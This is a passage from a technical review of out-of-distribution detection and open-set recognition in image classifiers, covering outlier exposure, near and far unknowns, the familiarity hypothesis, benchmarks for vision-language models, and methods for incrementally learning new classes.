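| Digits | Printed letters | 49.5% | 90.7% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 46.0% | 48.0% | 42.8% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Other CIFAR-100 classes | 23.4% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 36.0% |

The background class is a fairer comparison than plain softmax, because the softmax network never trained on known unknowns. The gains over the background class are large for Devanagari characters and small for photographs. The entropic loss did worse than plain softmax on house numbers. Multiplying the softmax score by the feature length improved the objectosphere results on photographs to 54.5% and 43.3%.

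The results also depend on which known unknowns the network trains on. Training on handwritten letters made the digit network robust to photographs, but training on photographs didn't make it robust to letters. Outside image data, *Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach* (2021) reports that the objectosphere loss gave 89% fewer inconclusive results than the entropic loss in identifying amino acids.

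In a 2019 survey, Boult and colleagues, who include all three developers of these losses, judged that this kind of training works better in practice than OpenMax, even though its open space risk is formally unbounded. The final decision still uses a softmax threshold. Training on letters makes the feature vectors of similar inputs short but doesn't limit the length of the feature vectors of other inputs.

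Outlier exposure, from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, uses nearly the same loss with much more varied outliers. For a classifier, training minimizes

$$\mathbb E_{\text{known}}\big[-\log \hat p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac1C\sum_{k=1}^{C}\log \hat p_k(x')\Big],$$

where $y$ is the correct class of a known input $x$, and $x'$ is an outlier. The second term is the entropic loss for a known unknown, with a weight. It lowers confidence on outliers without directly penalizing the length of their features. Hendrycks and colleagues took networks that had already had ordinary training and trained them a little further with it, drawing outliers for small photographs from a collection of 80 million web images, after removing any that appeared in the CIFAR datasets.

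| Known data | Softmax AUROC | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Film reviews (text) | 0.616 | 0.893 |

They also report that the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. This rate isn't comparable with FPR@95 as used here, because they treated unknown inputs as the positives. Their figure is the share of known images that the detector wrongly flags as unknown when it catches 95% of unknown ones.

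Variety in the training outliers seems to matter. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise, the network quickly memorized the noise pattern and detected new kinds of outlier no better than before. A house-number classifier trained with natural images as outliers learned to flag emojis. This is more encouraging than Dhamija and colleagues' result with photographs and letters, but the house-number classifier already rejected unknown inputs very well, with an AUROC of 0.98 before the extra training.

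*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) notes that many such studies train on images of cats, cars and birds and then test on images of bedrooms, towers and patches of ground. It argues that unknown classes that resemble the known ones are more relevant to safety-critical uses.

### Near and far unknowns

Researchers call unknown classes near if they resemble the known ones and far if they don't. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark that covers nearly 40 methods on ImageNet, reports results for the two groups separately. When CIFAR-10 is the known data, the near group consists of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which contain similar objects. For ImageNet, according to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the split is based on how hard detection proved in practice rather than on strict similarity of meaning. Near unknowns on ImageNet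 are therefore harder to detect partly by definition.

Vaze and colleagues avoided this circularity by sorting unknown classes by their similarity to the known ones before any testing. For birds, they measured similarity by labelled attributes such as bill shape and breast colour. The AUROC of the maximum logit was 0.88 for species that shared few attributes with the known ones and 0.79 for species that shared many. For ImageNet, they used distance in a tree of word meanings, and the AUROC was 0.79 for distant classes and 0.73 for close ones. Increasing the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.006. In Krumpl and colleagues' study, the type of unknown accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, more than the choice of detector, the choice of training or the interaction between them (21%).

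*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest recent comparison, of 21 detectors on eight modern classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table gives results for the most accurate of these classifiers, EVA02-L, with the detector that did best on each set of unknown images.

| Unknown images | OpenOOD group | Best FPR@95 | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | far | 1.2% | 0.998 |
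| OpenImage-O | far | 5.8% | 0.988 |
| NINCO | near | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| Textures | far | 21.2% | 0.941 |
| SSB-Hard | near | 33.1% | 0.927 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | neither | 65.0% | 0.842 |

The classifier can look nearly perfect or nearly useless, depending on the row. The order of difficulty also differs from the official groups, since Textures counts as far but was harder than NINCO. Some of the difficulty with Textures may come from images that show known classes, which count as errors when the detector accepts them. Every NINCO image was checked to prevent this.

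Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of 655 images from ImageNet's validation set. Each was originally labelled as a known class, but later annotators agreed that it shows something outside all 1,000 classes. For example, an image of a Denison barb, a small fish, was labelled "electric ray". Because these images come from the same source as the known ones, a detector can't rely on differences in photographic style. The people who labelled ImageNet also got these images wrong, so 65% is probably closer to a worst case than to a typical result.

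Even so, the other figures are probably optimistic. Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the best detector for each row after seeing the results, which isn't possible when the unknown inputs haven't arrived yet. EVA02-L was also trained on labels from the full ImageNet collection of about 21,000 classes before its final training on 1,000. SSB-Hard takes its unknown classes from that collection, so the network may have had labelled examples of them.

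Across the eight classifiers, the lowest FPR@95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k was 64.4%. Versions of the Mahalanobis score with rescaled features performed best for six of the eight, though often by small margins. Garrepalli's finding that distances in feature space were no better than guessing therefore doesn't hold for modern networks and better-designed distances.

The choice of distance can make a detector fail even on an easy test. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) describes a nearest-neighbour score that uses features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The score compared each image with 25,000 ImageNet images, using a threshold that accepted 95% of held-back known images. The same threshold also accepted between 93.7% and 99.3% of the images in four traditional far sets. For iNaturalist, one of those sets, the best detector on EVA02-L accepted 1.2%. Whether an unknown class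 is near or far depends on the features and the score.

Developers of new methods now tend to emphasize near unknowns. *BootOOD* (2025), which trains on synthetic outliers, reports its largest gains on near unknowns and claims to beat methods that use real outliers on CIFAR-100. In *△Energy*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) work with models like CLIP, which classify an image by its similarity to the name of each class. They score an image by the change in energy after setting its highest similarities to zero, and report AUROC gains of 10% to 25% over recent methods. They also prove that the score ranks a known image above an unknown one, but the proof assumes that the known image already has the higher maximum similarity, which is the assumption most likely to fail with near unknowns.

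With models that match images to text, known unknowns can also be given as words. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model for 20 close relatives of each known class and removed any that were known classes, which left about 19,600 names. They scored each image by the share of its total similarity that went to the known names rather than the extra ones. For one model, SigLIP2, this cut FPR@95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k from 71.8% to 51.3%. Names from a general dictionary, chosen to be unlike the known classes, only reduced it to 68.9%. When the extra list was the correct names of all 522 unknown classes, it dropped to 6.0%. The model's features could therefore separate most of these images from the known classes, but this required a list of names that nobody would have in advance.

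## Why unknown inputs can look known

Logit scores help detect unknown images partly because networks tend to give these images shorter feature vectors. In 2022, Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis to explain this. According to the hypothesis, the maximum logit drops for an unknown image mainly because the features the network learned for its known classes are missing, not because the network detects new features.

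Suppose a network trained on cats and dogs receives a photograph of an elephant. The network probably has no feature for trunks or tusks, since neither helps distinguish cats from dogs. If the logits are low, it is probably because the elephant's head doesn't activate the features for muzzles and whiskers.

In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images of the known classes averaged about ten features with an activation above 1, while images of the other four classes averaged about six. But it's unclear from these counts whether the missing activations would have come from the object or its background.

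### The blurring experiment

Dietterich and Guyer tested which of a network's features depend on the object in a photograph. They used PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each object. They trained the network on eight classes, including birds and dogs, and treated seven others, including cats and buses, as unknown. They replaced the object in each photograph with a heavily blurred copy, left the background sharp, and compared the network's features before and after. Any feature whose activation changed must depend at least partly on the object. Blurring preserves the object's outline, so the method can miss features that respond only to shape.

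A feature is a presence feature for a class if blurring lowered its average activation on images of that class, and an absence feature if blurring raised it. It is also positive or negative for the class, according to the sign of its weight in the class's logit, which gives four types in all. The last column of the table shows how much each type contributed to the shortfall of the unknown image with the lowest maximum logit, compared with an average known image.

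| Feature type | Activation after blurring | Weight | Logit after blurring | Shortfall on one unknown image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | falls | positive | falls | 6.23 |
| Negative absence | rises | negative | falls | 1.11 |
| Negative presence | falls | negative | rises | 0.13 |
| Positive absence | rises | positive | rises | 0.05 |

Positive presence features account for 83% of this shortfall and nearly all the variation in the maximum logit across the 857 unknown images. Features that count against the known classes contributed almost nothing, although an unknown object could also have lowered the logits by activating many of them.

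In a 2024 talk, Dietterich gave the example of an elephant with wings, which he expects a classifier to recognize as an ordinary elephant. Suppose a system accepts an input if its maximum logit reaches 4, and an elephant's trunk, ears and legs add 3, 2 and 1 to the elephant logit. The winged elephant still has all three features, so it scores 6 and the system accepts it. An ordinary elephant with its trunk hidden behind a tree scores 3, so the system rejects it as unknown. If the network also has a bird class, the wings may raise the bird logit, but that can't lower the maximum.

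The elephant with wings is a thought experiment, but blurring photographs tests the effect of hiding a familiar feature, such as the trunk. The AUROC for separating known from unknown images fell from 0.671 with sharp photographs to 0.540 when the objects in the known images were blurred. Dietterich and Guyer also expect a system to miss an unknown object that appears next to a familiar one, because the familiar object keeps the maximum logit high. They suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately.

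They also predicted that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis score, which doesn't select the features relevant to each class. On CIFAR-10, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.883 and the Mahalanobis score 0.597. This gap supports the familiarity hypothesis less than it appears to, because Mahalanobis scores with rescaled features have since done very well on modern networks. The hypothesis explains how the maximum logit works, but it doesn't show that distances must fail. Dietterich concluded that detecting something like the wings would require distances or a model of how features occur together.

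### What the scores measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither feature-based nor logit-based methods measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature methods measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training examples, and logit methods measure whether the classifier is uncertain about which of its labels to assign. An unknown input can have features close to those of the training examples and receive a confident label, so both kinds of method can miss it.

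One of their networks learned to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. That task doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs, and the network's features for dog images overlapped almost completely with those for cat images. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting dogs, barely better than guessing. Another small network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. In general, very different images can have similar features in a network.

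In *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, Lang (2024) uses "familiarity trap" to mean confident confusion between new classes and similar known ones, such as dogs and cats. A network can also confuse dogs with trucks, which don't look alike to a person, so the similarity that matters is in the network's features.

Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" to estimate how much of the error comes from overlapping features. They collected features for known and unknown images from four networks trained on ImageNet, trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups, and tested it on held-out images. Unlike a real detector, the oracle trains on labelled examples from the same unknown data it is tested on. It still made many errors on the harder sets. Li and colleagues call 1 minus its AUROC the "irreducible error".

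The reasoning behind this floor is simple. A feature method computes its score from the features $z$ alone, so two images with the same features get the same score. The best possible ranking orders inputs by the ratio

$$\frac{p(z\mid\text{known})}{p(z\mid\text{unknown})},$$

and no other score computed from $z$ can have a higher AUROC. This also limits logit methods, because a network computes its logits from the same features.

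A linear oracle only approximates this floor, which may be lower than the oracle's error. Suppose a single feature lies between −1 and 1 for known inputs, while half the unknown inputs are at −3 and half are at 3. A linear score has an AUROC of 0.5, but distance from zero separates the groups perfectly. Even so, in Li and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000, the best of six standard scores was consistently worse than the oracle.

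Much of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle comes from irrelevant features. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and unknown inputs differ from known ones by 3 units in only one of them. Distance in that feature alone gives an AUROC of about 0.97, but distance in all 100 gives about 0.67 because random variation in the other 99 hides most of the difference.

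Li and colleagues measured this effect by finding the main directions of variation across the features of known and unknown inputs together and keeping the number that worked best. The Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But with one network, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection there and made it worse on Textures and iNaturalist. A developer who doesn't know what the unknown inputs will be can't make this choice in advance.

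### Uncertainty about the wrong thing

Logit methods also do poorly on known images that are hard to label. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse on it fits three ImageNet classes, so a classifier may well be uncertain which to choose, though all three are known. Li and colleagues found that logit scores separated such multi-label images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Logit methods can also mistake unknown images for known ones. On the "striped" images in Textures, which the networks hadn't trained on, logit scores did about as well as guessing.

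They also measured FPR@95 for 14 networks on three sets of unknown images. The average was 66.5% for maximum softmax and above 60% for the maximum logit, entropy and energy. Results varied widely by image set and network. For the maximum logit, FPR@95 was about 74% on ImageNet-OOD and 49% on Textures, but the largest network had 45% and 34%, respectively.

One of their examples is less convincing. It uses a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A detector based on logit scores accepted about 95% of the sentence pairs in SNLI, a dataset drawn from image captions. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so this is covariate shift, and in most applications the model should answer. Accepting those pairs is a failure only if the user wants to detect every change in the source of the text.

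### The usual remedies

Outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain on example outliers, improved detection of most kinds of new class in Li and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10. It didn't help with handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy on the known classes, by more than 10% when their appearance had changed. A network that learns to be uncertain about many unusual images can also become uncertain about an unusual photograph of a cat. The drop in accuracy may depend on the training procedure, since Li and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues used outliers only for a short period after ordinary training.

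Adding an "anything else" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the added class.

Combining the two kinds of score doesn't solve the problem either. A simple sum of the Mahalanobis and softmax scores helped some networks on Textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. If a network gives a dog the features of a cat, the dog will look like a cat on both scores.

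Bayesian methods and ensembles estimate how uncertain a model's parameters remain after training. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as training examples accumulate, even though the number of unknown classes stays the same. They fitted a Bayesian final layer on fixed features to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and it got worse at detecting unknown inputs when given more training data.

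This argument doesn't rule out every ensemble. Enough examples fix the parameters of a linear layer, and therefore its outputs for all inputs, but more flexible networks can agree on every cat and dog and still disagree about an aeroplane, however many cats and dogs they train on. Dietterich and Guyer suggest that ensembles need to vary the features themselves to improve detection much.

Generative models estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution, but Li and colleagues show with a small example that a better model of the known data can be a worse detector of unknown inputs. Known inputs follow a normal distribution around 0 and unknown inputs follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the known inputs gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far below 0 gives 0.92, because it ranks smaller numbers as more familiar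 and known inputs tend to be smaller.

The wrong model scores higher only because the unknown inputs lie on the right. If they were around −2, its AUROC would drop to 0.08, while the correct model would still score 0.86. The example shows that density isn't the best score for one particular kind of unknown, but it gives no reason to prefer a wrong model when we can't foresee which kind will appear. Li and colleagues have stronger evidence from real images. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, was trained on ImageNet and failed badly at detecting images from the Textures dataset. It often reconstructed those images accurately from noisy versions, although it had never trained on them.

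Performance improves only slowly with model size. The largest model that Li and colleagues tested, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, was trained on internet-scale data, but its linear oracle still had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD (an AUROC below 0.95).

### How far "irreducible" holds

The floor applies to one network's features, which retraining can change. Dietterich and Guyer tested this with CIFAR-100, using ten known classes and ten unknown ones. Training the network on the other 80 classes as well raised the AUROC of the maximum logit, still taken over only the ten known classes, from 0.757 to 0.886. None of the 80 extra classes was among the unknown ones, so the network had learned features that were useful beyond the classes it trained on.

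A larger comparison of 54 networks by Li and colleagues is harder to interpret. The networks that did best on ImageNet-OOD had first trained on the full ImageNet collection. Their detection scores rose sharply, while their accuracy on the known classes changed little. But ImageNet-OOD takes its images from that same collection, so these networks had already trained on the supposedly unknown classes. The comparison shows that better features improve detection, but not that features learned from one set of classes will work for classes nobody foresaw.

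In principle, a network could remove almost all the overlap between known and unknown classes by keeping the whole image as its features. Dogs and cats would then always differ, but so would two photographs of the same cat in different light. Most of the features would be irrelevant, so choosing a distance measure would be harder. Training a classifier removes much of this irrelevant detail, but it may also remove details that distinguish an unknown class.

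The 5% figure is therefore not a permanent limit. It is harder to avoid deciding which differences matter, as Li and colleagues show with a dataset of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model of breed frequencies would treat any dog as much less familiar than any cat. That doesn't help someone who wants to detect animals other than dogs and cats. A model with only two categories, dog and cat, would suit that purpose better, but it couldn't flag a new breed.

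No one seems to have published a direct reply to Li and colleagues, but other results limit how much one can conclude from their experiments. Their comparison of six scores doesn't include the Mahalanobis score with rescaled features, so some of the gap they found may come from their choice of distance. However, SigLIP2 separated most unknown images from known ones only when it had the correct names of the unknown classes, which supports their point about irrelevant features.

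### When the label list is a list of prompts

Dietterich expects foundation models, which train on very broad data, to provide better features for detecting new things. His example is the Onewheel, an electric board with a single wheel. It might still be new to such a model, but the model should have features that separate it from familiar objects. Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, have no fixed list of classes, so it is less clear what "unknown" means for them.

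Dong, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels*, describe how a user can turn such a model into a classifier. CLIP, the most widely used one in this research, trained on 400 million image-text pairs and learned to give each image and its matching text similar vectors. The user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a cat". If the image has vector $f$ and the prompt for class $k$ has vector $t_k$, then

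$$\hat p(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\cos(f,t_k)/\tau)}{\sum_{k'}\exp(\cos(f,t_{k'})/\tau)}.$$

The constant $\tau$, called the temperature, controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the result. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.01 and a photograph of a fox has a similarity of 0.22 to the cat prompt and 0.25 to the dog prompt. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 95%. If the user adds the prompt "a photo of a fox" and its similarity is 0.30, the same model gives "fox" a probability of 99%.

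The prompts therefore define the known classes. Zhu and colleagues, for example, count every class outside the task's list as unknown. By this definition, the fox was unknown until the user typed its name, even though the model could already recognize foxes. A class missing from the task's labels needs a different solution from a class the model cannot recognize.

| | Model can recognize it | Model cannot recognize it |
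|---|---|---|
| On the task's list | ordinary classification | the name is there but doesn't help; the model may need training |
| Not on the list | adding the name may be enough | adding the name won't help; the model may need training |

Most tests of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection measure only whether a system rejects things that are not on its list of classes. Two benchmarks from 2026 instead look for things that vision-language models have trouble recognizing.

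### Two benchmarks for vision-language models

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *OODBench* that developers often don't disclose what a model was trained on, so nobody can be sure that a class is new to it. They instead look for objects of familiar classes in unfamiliar circumstances. The object may have little to do with the picture's main subject, or its form may be unusual. A cup at the edge of a street scene and a badly crushed bicycle would be examples.

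To find such objects, Lin and colleagues used several models that score how well an image matches a text. An object went into the hard group if all the models scored it as a poor match, and into the easier group if only some did. People then checked the results. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items, 18,000 of them hard. The questions progress from whether an object is present to counting and reasoning. The researchers tested ten models and report that performance dropped notably, even though the classes are common.

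The benchmark's cases are defined as "semantic OOD", but it is also described as a test of covariate shift. In this report's terms, most of these cases are covariate shift, because a crushed bicycle is still a bicycle. Lower scores are likely because the benchmark's objects were selected from those that similar models had already matched poorly.

In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) test a wider range of concepts with a benchmark called OODConceptBench. They wrote 560 short phrases in seven categories, including fictional things, "cultural blindspots" and concepts affected by the passage of time. They collected images from web searches and image generators, then used a version of CLIP to remove those close to common ImageNet classes or to a set of rarer references. This left 30,752 images. A harder subset contains the 14,285 that CLIP matched less well to their own phrases.

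The study tested 37 models by comparing each image's vector with the vector for its phrase. It counted a model as recognizing a concept if the similarity exceeded a threshold set separately for that model. To set each threshold, the study took 2,000 images from four ordinary datasets, found each image's highest similarity to any of 553 phrases, and chose a level that about 5% of these highest similarities exceeded.

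Recognition rates ranged from 1.3% to 79.8% on the full set and from 0.5% to 59.6% on the harder subset. The table shows the averages by model release year.

| Release year | Full set | Harder subset |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 61.6% | 22.8% |
| 2022 | 73.6% | 48.4% |
| 2023 | 62.9% | 41.1% |
| 2024 | 74.6% | 51.4% |
| 2025 | 72.5% | 52.4% |

Newer models did not always do better, but the yearly averages may depend heavily on which models were in each group, since versions of OpenAI's CLIP alone differed by 23 points on the harder subset. The results also cover only models that compare image and text vectors, none released after 2025, so they provide little evidence about newer systems that answer questions about images in words.

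Luo and colleagues emphasize that all 37 models did worse on the harder subset. Selection again explains some of this, because CLIP had matched those images poorly, but the result does show that the models tend to have trouble with the same images. Another possible cause is mislabelling. Luo and colleagues kept irrelevant results from their web searches and relied on later filters to deal with them. If a search returned the wrong object, CLIP would probably find it a poor match for the phrase, and the image could end up in the harder subset, where a model that correctly rejected the label would be marked wrong.

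The threshold is also an incomplete test of whether a model can recognize a concept, because it doesn't compare the correct phrase with the others. A model could rank the correct phrase first for every image and still fail if its similarities were too low. The seven categories also include changes in viewpoint, scale and surroundings, which are closer to covariate shift than to new concepts.

Even a genuine failure to match may be due to the name rather than the image. Dong and colleagues describe studies in which models classified images better after researchers replaced rare terms with common synonyms, or scientific species names with everyday English ones. Luo and colleagues used the same template, "a photo of", for every phrase and didn't adjust the wording for any model. Some of the concepts a model failed to recognize may therefore need only a more familiar name, while others would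 need new training images.

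## From flagging an unknown to learning a new class

A user can add foxes to a vision-language model that already recognizes them by typing the name, but an ordinary classifier of cats and dogs has to learn foxes from examples. Rudd and colleagues divide this learning into four tasks: detecting unknown inputs, choosing which of them to label, labelling them, and updating the model. Bendale and Boult's formal definition has only three parts because every flagged input goes to the labeller, with no separate step for choosing.

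Suppose the classifier receives 400 pictures of cats and dogs and 100 of foxes. Its threshold accepts 95% of known inputs, so it flags 20 of the cats and dogs. It also flags 60 of the foxes and labels the other 40 as cats or dogs. The system keeps the 80 flagged pictures in a buffer, and a quarter of them are cats or dogs.

If a person labels the whole buffer, the 20 false alarms waste some time but do no lasting harm, because the person labels them "cat" or "dog". But nobody looks at the 40 foxes the system missed. If the system instead treats the buffer as one new class without human review, a quarter of that class's training examples are wrong.

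The missed foxes also distort the new class, because they are the ones that look most like cats and dogs. Suppose a single feature averages 0 for the known animals and 1.9 for foxes, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A threshold of 1.645 then flags about 5% of the known animals and 60% of the foxes, as in the example. The flagged foxes average 2.5. A nearest-class-mean classifier trained on all 100 foxes would put its boundary at 0.95 and recognize 83% of later foxes. Trained on only the 60 flagged foxes, it would put the boundary at 1.27 and recognize 74%.

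Adding the 20 cats and dogs to the fox class barely changes this figure, to 75%, so here the missing foxes do more harm than the wrong labels. With more features, wrong labels could do more harm, because they could pull the average in directions unrelated to foxes.

Jafarzadeh and colleagues criticized experiments that supplied labels even for the unknown inputs a system had missed. Such an experiment would give 83% here instead of the correct 74%. Bendale and Boult acknowledged that they assumed perfect labels in every round of training, and they warned that errors would compound if a system used its own answers as labels.

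### Nearest Non-Outlier

Bendale and Boult's own system, Nearest Non-Outlier, extends the nearest-class-mean classifier. It first learns a matrix $W$ that maps an image's features into a smaller space, in which images tend to lie near the mean of their own class. The score for class $k$ is then, up to a constant that is the same for every class,

$$f_k(x)=1-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\|W^{\top}x-W^{\top}\mu_k\| ,$$

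where $\mu_k$ is the mean of the class and $\tau$ is a fixed radius. The system picks the class with the highest score, or answers "unknown" if no score is above zero. With $\tau=4$, a fox 3 units from the dog mean scores 0.25 for dog, and the system accepts it as a dog. A fox more than 4 units from every mean is unknown.

To learn the fox class, the system averages the features of the labelled foxes and adds the result to its list of means. The matrix and the radius don't change, so an update takes very little compute. Learning the matrix, by contrast, took 15 hours with 50 classes and 22 hours with 200.

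Bendale and Boult tested the system on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet's 2010 edition, letting it learn up to 500 and keeping the other 500 unknown. In one experiment it learned the matrix from 50 classes and then added 50 more at a time until it had 200. In another it started with 200 and grew to 500. After each step they tested it on the known classes, first alone and then mixed with 100, 200 or 500 unknown ones. The features came from SIFT, a hand-designed method for describing small image patches that predates the use of deep networks for this task.

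Without unknown classes, Nearest Non-Outlier was about as accurate as the ordinary nearest-class-mean classifier. With 500 known and 500 unknown classes, its accuracy was almost 74% higher in relative terms. That gain is less impressive than it sounds, because the ordinary classifier can't label a picture "unknown" and so gets every unknown picture wrong, and these make up about half the test. A system that labeled every picture "unknown" would score about 50%. The 1-vs-Set machine did slightly better than Nearest Non-Outlier with 50 known classes, but it couldn't add more.

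A single radius for all classes works poorly when some classes vary more than others. Suppose goldfish all lie within 1 unit of their mean, while cats range up to 4 units from theirs. A radius of 4 would accept a carp 3 units from the goldfish mean as a goldfish, and a radius of 1 would reject many cats. Rudd and colleagues blame this rigid model for the large performance gap between Nearest Non-Outlier and their Extreme Value Machine on ImageNet.

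Their comparison has two weaknesses. Jafarzadeh and colleagues point out that the network supplying the features had trained on all the ImageNet classes, including those the test treated as unknown, so the features already separated the classes the system was supposed to discover. The two classifiers also used different distance measures, because the Extreme Value Machine needed cosine similarity and Nearest Non-Outlier rejected nearly everything when it used that measure.

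### Adding a class to the Extreme Value Machine

The Extreme Value Machine fits a curve around each training example, using the distances to the nearest examples of other classes. Adding a fox class therefore requires a new curve for each fox example and can change the curves of nearby dog examples. To avoid going back to all the old data, Rudd and colleagues fit the new curves using only the new batch and the extreme vectors, which are the old examples kept after pruning. They then prune the old extreme vectors and the new examples together.

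In the ImageNet test by Rudd and colleagues, the machine grew from 50 classes to 200 in this way. By the end it had used 255,224 training examples and stored 74,845 of them. A rival method that updates a density estimate was too slow at this scale. After 24 hours it had absorbed fewer than 40 examples, and they estimated that it would need about 18 years to finish.

*Exploring the Open World Using Incremental Extreme Value Machines* (Koch, Liebezeit and colleagues, 2022) worked out which old curves need refitting. Suppose the machine fitted a dog's curve to its four nearest examples of other classes, at distances of 3, 4, 5 and 6. A new fox 8 units away isn't among the nearest four, so the curve stays the same. A fox 4.5 units away displaces the example at 6, so the machine refits the curve. To decide whether to refit, the machine only has to check one stored distance per example, here 6.

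This rule gives exactly the same result as full retraining, as long as the machine hasn't pruned any examples. Koch and colleagues report that it cut training time by a factor of 28. The speedup depends on the sizes of the batch and the tail. On a set of handwritten digits, only 0.56% of the curves needed refitting when the batch and tail sizes were both 5, but 99.5% did when both were 250. The tail that Rudd and colleagues chose for ImageNet covered about half the initial training set, so the rule would probably have saved them very little time.

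Pruning stored examples makes later updates less reliable. A dog example that looks redundant when the system knows only cats and dogs may lie right on the class boundary once foxes are added, and by then the system may have discarded it.

Jafarzadeh and colleagues also changed how far each class reaches. Half-distances leave no room for an undiscovered class between two known ones, so the researchers replaced the multiplier of 0.5 with 0.45, which best separated known from unknown images in their validation data. They used a larger multiplier for newly discovered classes, because a class with only a few examples otherwise covers too little space.

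### Choosing what to label

People can't label everything, so the system needs a way to select inputs for them to label. The inputs that look least familiar often come from just a few of the unknown classes, so a system that always selected those might collect 50 labelled aeroplanes and no foxes.

*Deep Active Learning in the Open World* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents ALOE, a method that combines novelty scores with clustering. ALOE starts with labels for a few classes and a large pool of unlabelled images. In each round, it sorts the pool into at least twice as many clusters as it can request labels. It picks the clusters in which its novelty detector flags the largest share of images, then requests a label for the most novel-looking image in each. Running detection before clustering worked less well, probably because it left fewer kinds of image to choose from.

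Xie and colleagues tested ALOE on three long-tailed datasets, where most classes have few images. ALOE began with labels for three classes on CIFAR100-LT and Places365-LT, and for ten of the 1,000 classes on ImageNet-LT. The table compares ALOE with rival methods of choosing what to label. It gives accuracy averaged over all classes, counting any class without labels as zero.

| Dataset | Labels | Random choice | Best rival | ALOE |
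|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100-LT | 250 | 0.392 | 0.449 | 0.479 |
| CIFAR100-LT | 750 | 0.553 | 0.652 | 0.650 |
| Places365-LT | 600 | 0.208 | 0.238 | 0.254 |
| Places365-LT | 2,000 | 0.275 | 0.304 | 0.310 |
| ImageNet-LT | 3,000 | 0.391 | 0.438 | 0.517 |
| ImageNet-LT | 10,000 | 0.541 | 0.631 | 0.617 |

Xie and colleagues say that ALOE needs 70% fewer labels than random choice to reach the same accuracy on ImageNet-LT. In their table, ALOE is clearly ahead early on, but its lead shrinks or disappears as labels accumulate. The table therefore doesn't quite support their description of ALOE as consistently the best method.

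Their explanation is that ALOE keeps looking for new classes after it has found most of them, when labels would be more useful for improving its recognition of the classes it already has. It is hard to switch to that at the right moment because the learner doesn't know how many classes exist. They suggest alternating between the two, first finding all the classes above a certain size, then learning those well, then looking for smaller ones.

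The classifier started from CLIP, whose features may already have separated many of the classes that had no labels yet. The results may therefore be optimistic for classes that those features don't separate. The pool of images was also complete from the start, whereas a deployed system has to decide as images arrive.

Some users want the opposite of what ALOE provides. *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification* (2026) treats labeling images of unknown classes as wasted effort. It uses one energy-based model to filter out images that probably belong to unknown classes and a second to pick the most informative of the rest. An ecologist who only needs better counts of 54 known taxa might prefer this method, although it would never learn a new taxon.

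### Learning without labels

Jafarzadeh and colleagues built learners that need no human labels after their initial training. Networks with fixed weights turn each image into features, which the learner then uses.

1. Classify the image, or reject it if it fits neither the original classes nor any class discovered since.
2. Put rejected images in a buffer, and wait until it holds more than 250.
3. Cluster the buffer with FINCH, an algorithm that links images to their nearest neighbours and doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance.
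4. Ignore clusters with fewer than 20 images.
5. Test the quality of the remaining clusters. A linear support vector machine looks at how widely the images in a cluster spread around its centre, measured by straight-line and by cosine distance. It rejects clusters that look like mixtures of several classes.
6. Give each cluster that passes a new class number, which serves as a pseudo-label for its images. Train the classifier on them and remove them from the buffer.
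7. Keep the other images for the next attempt.

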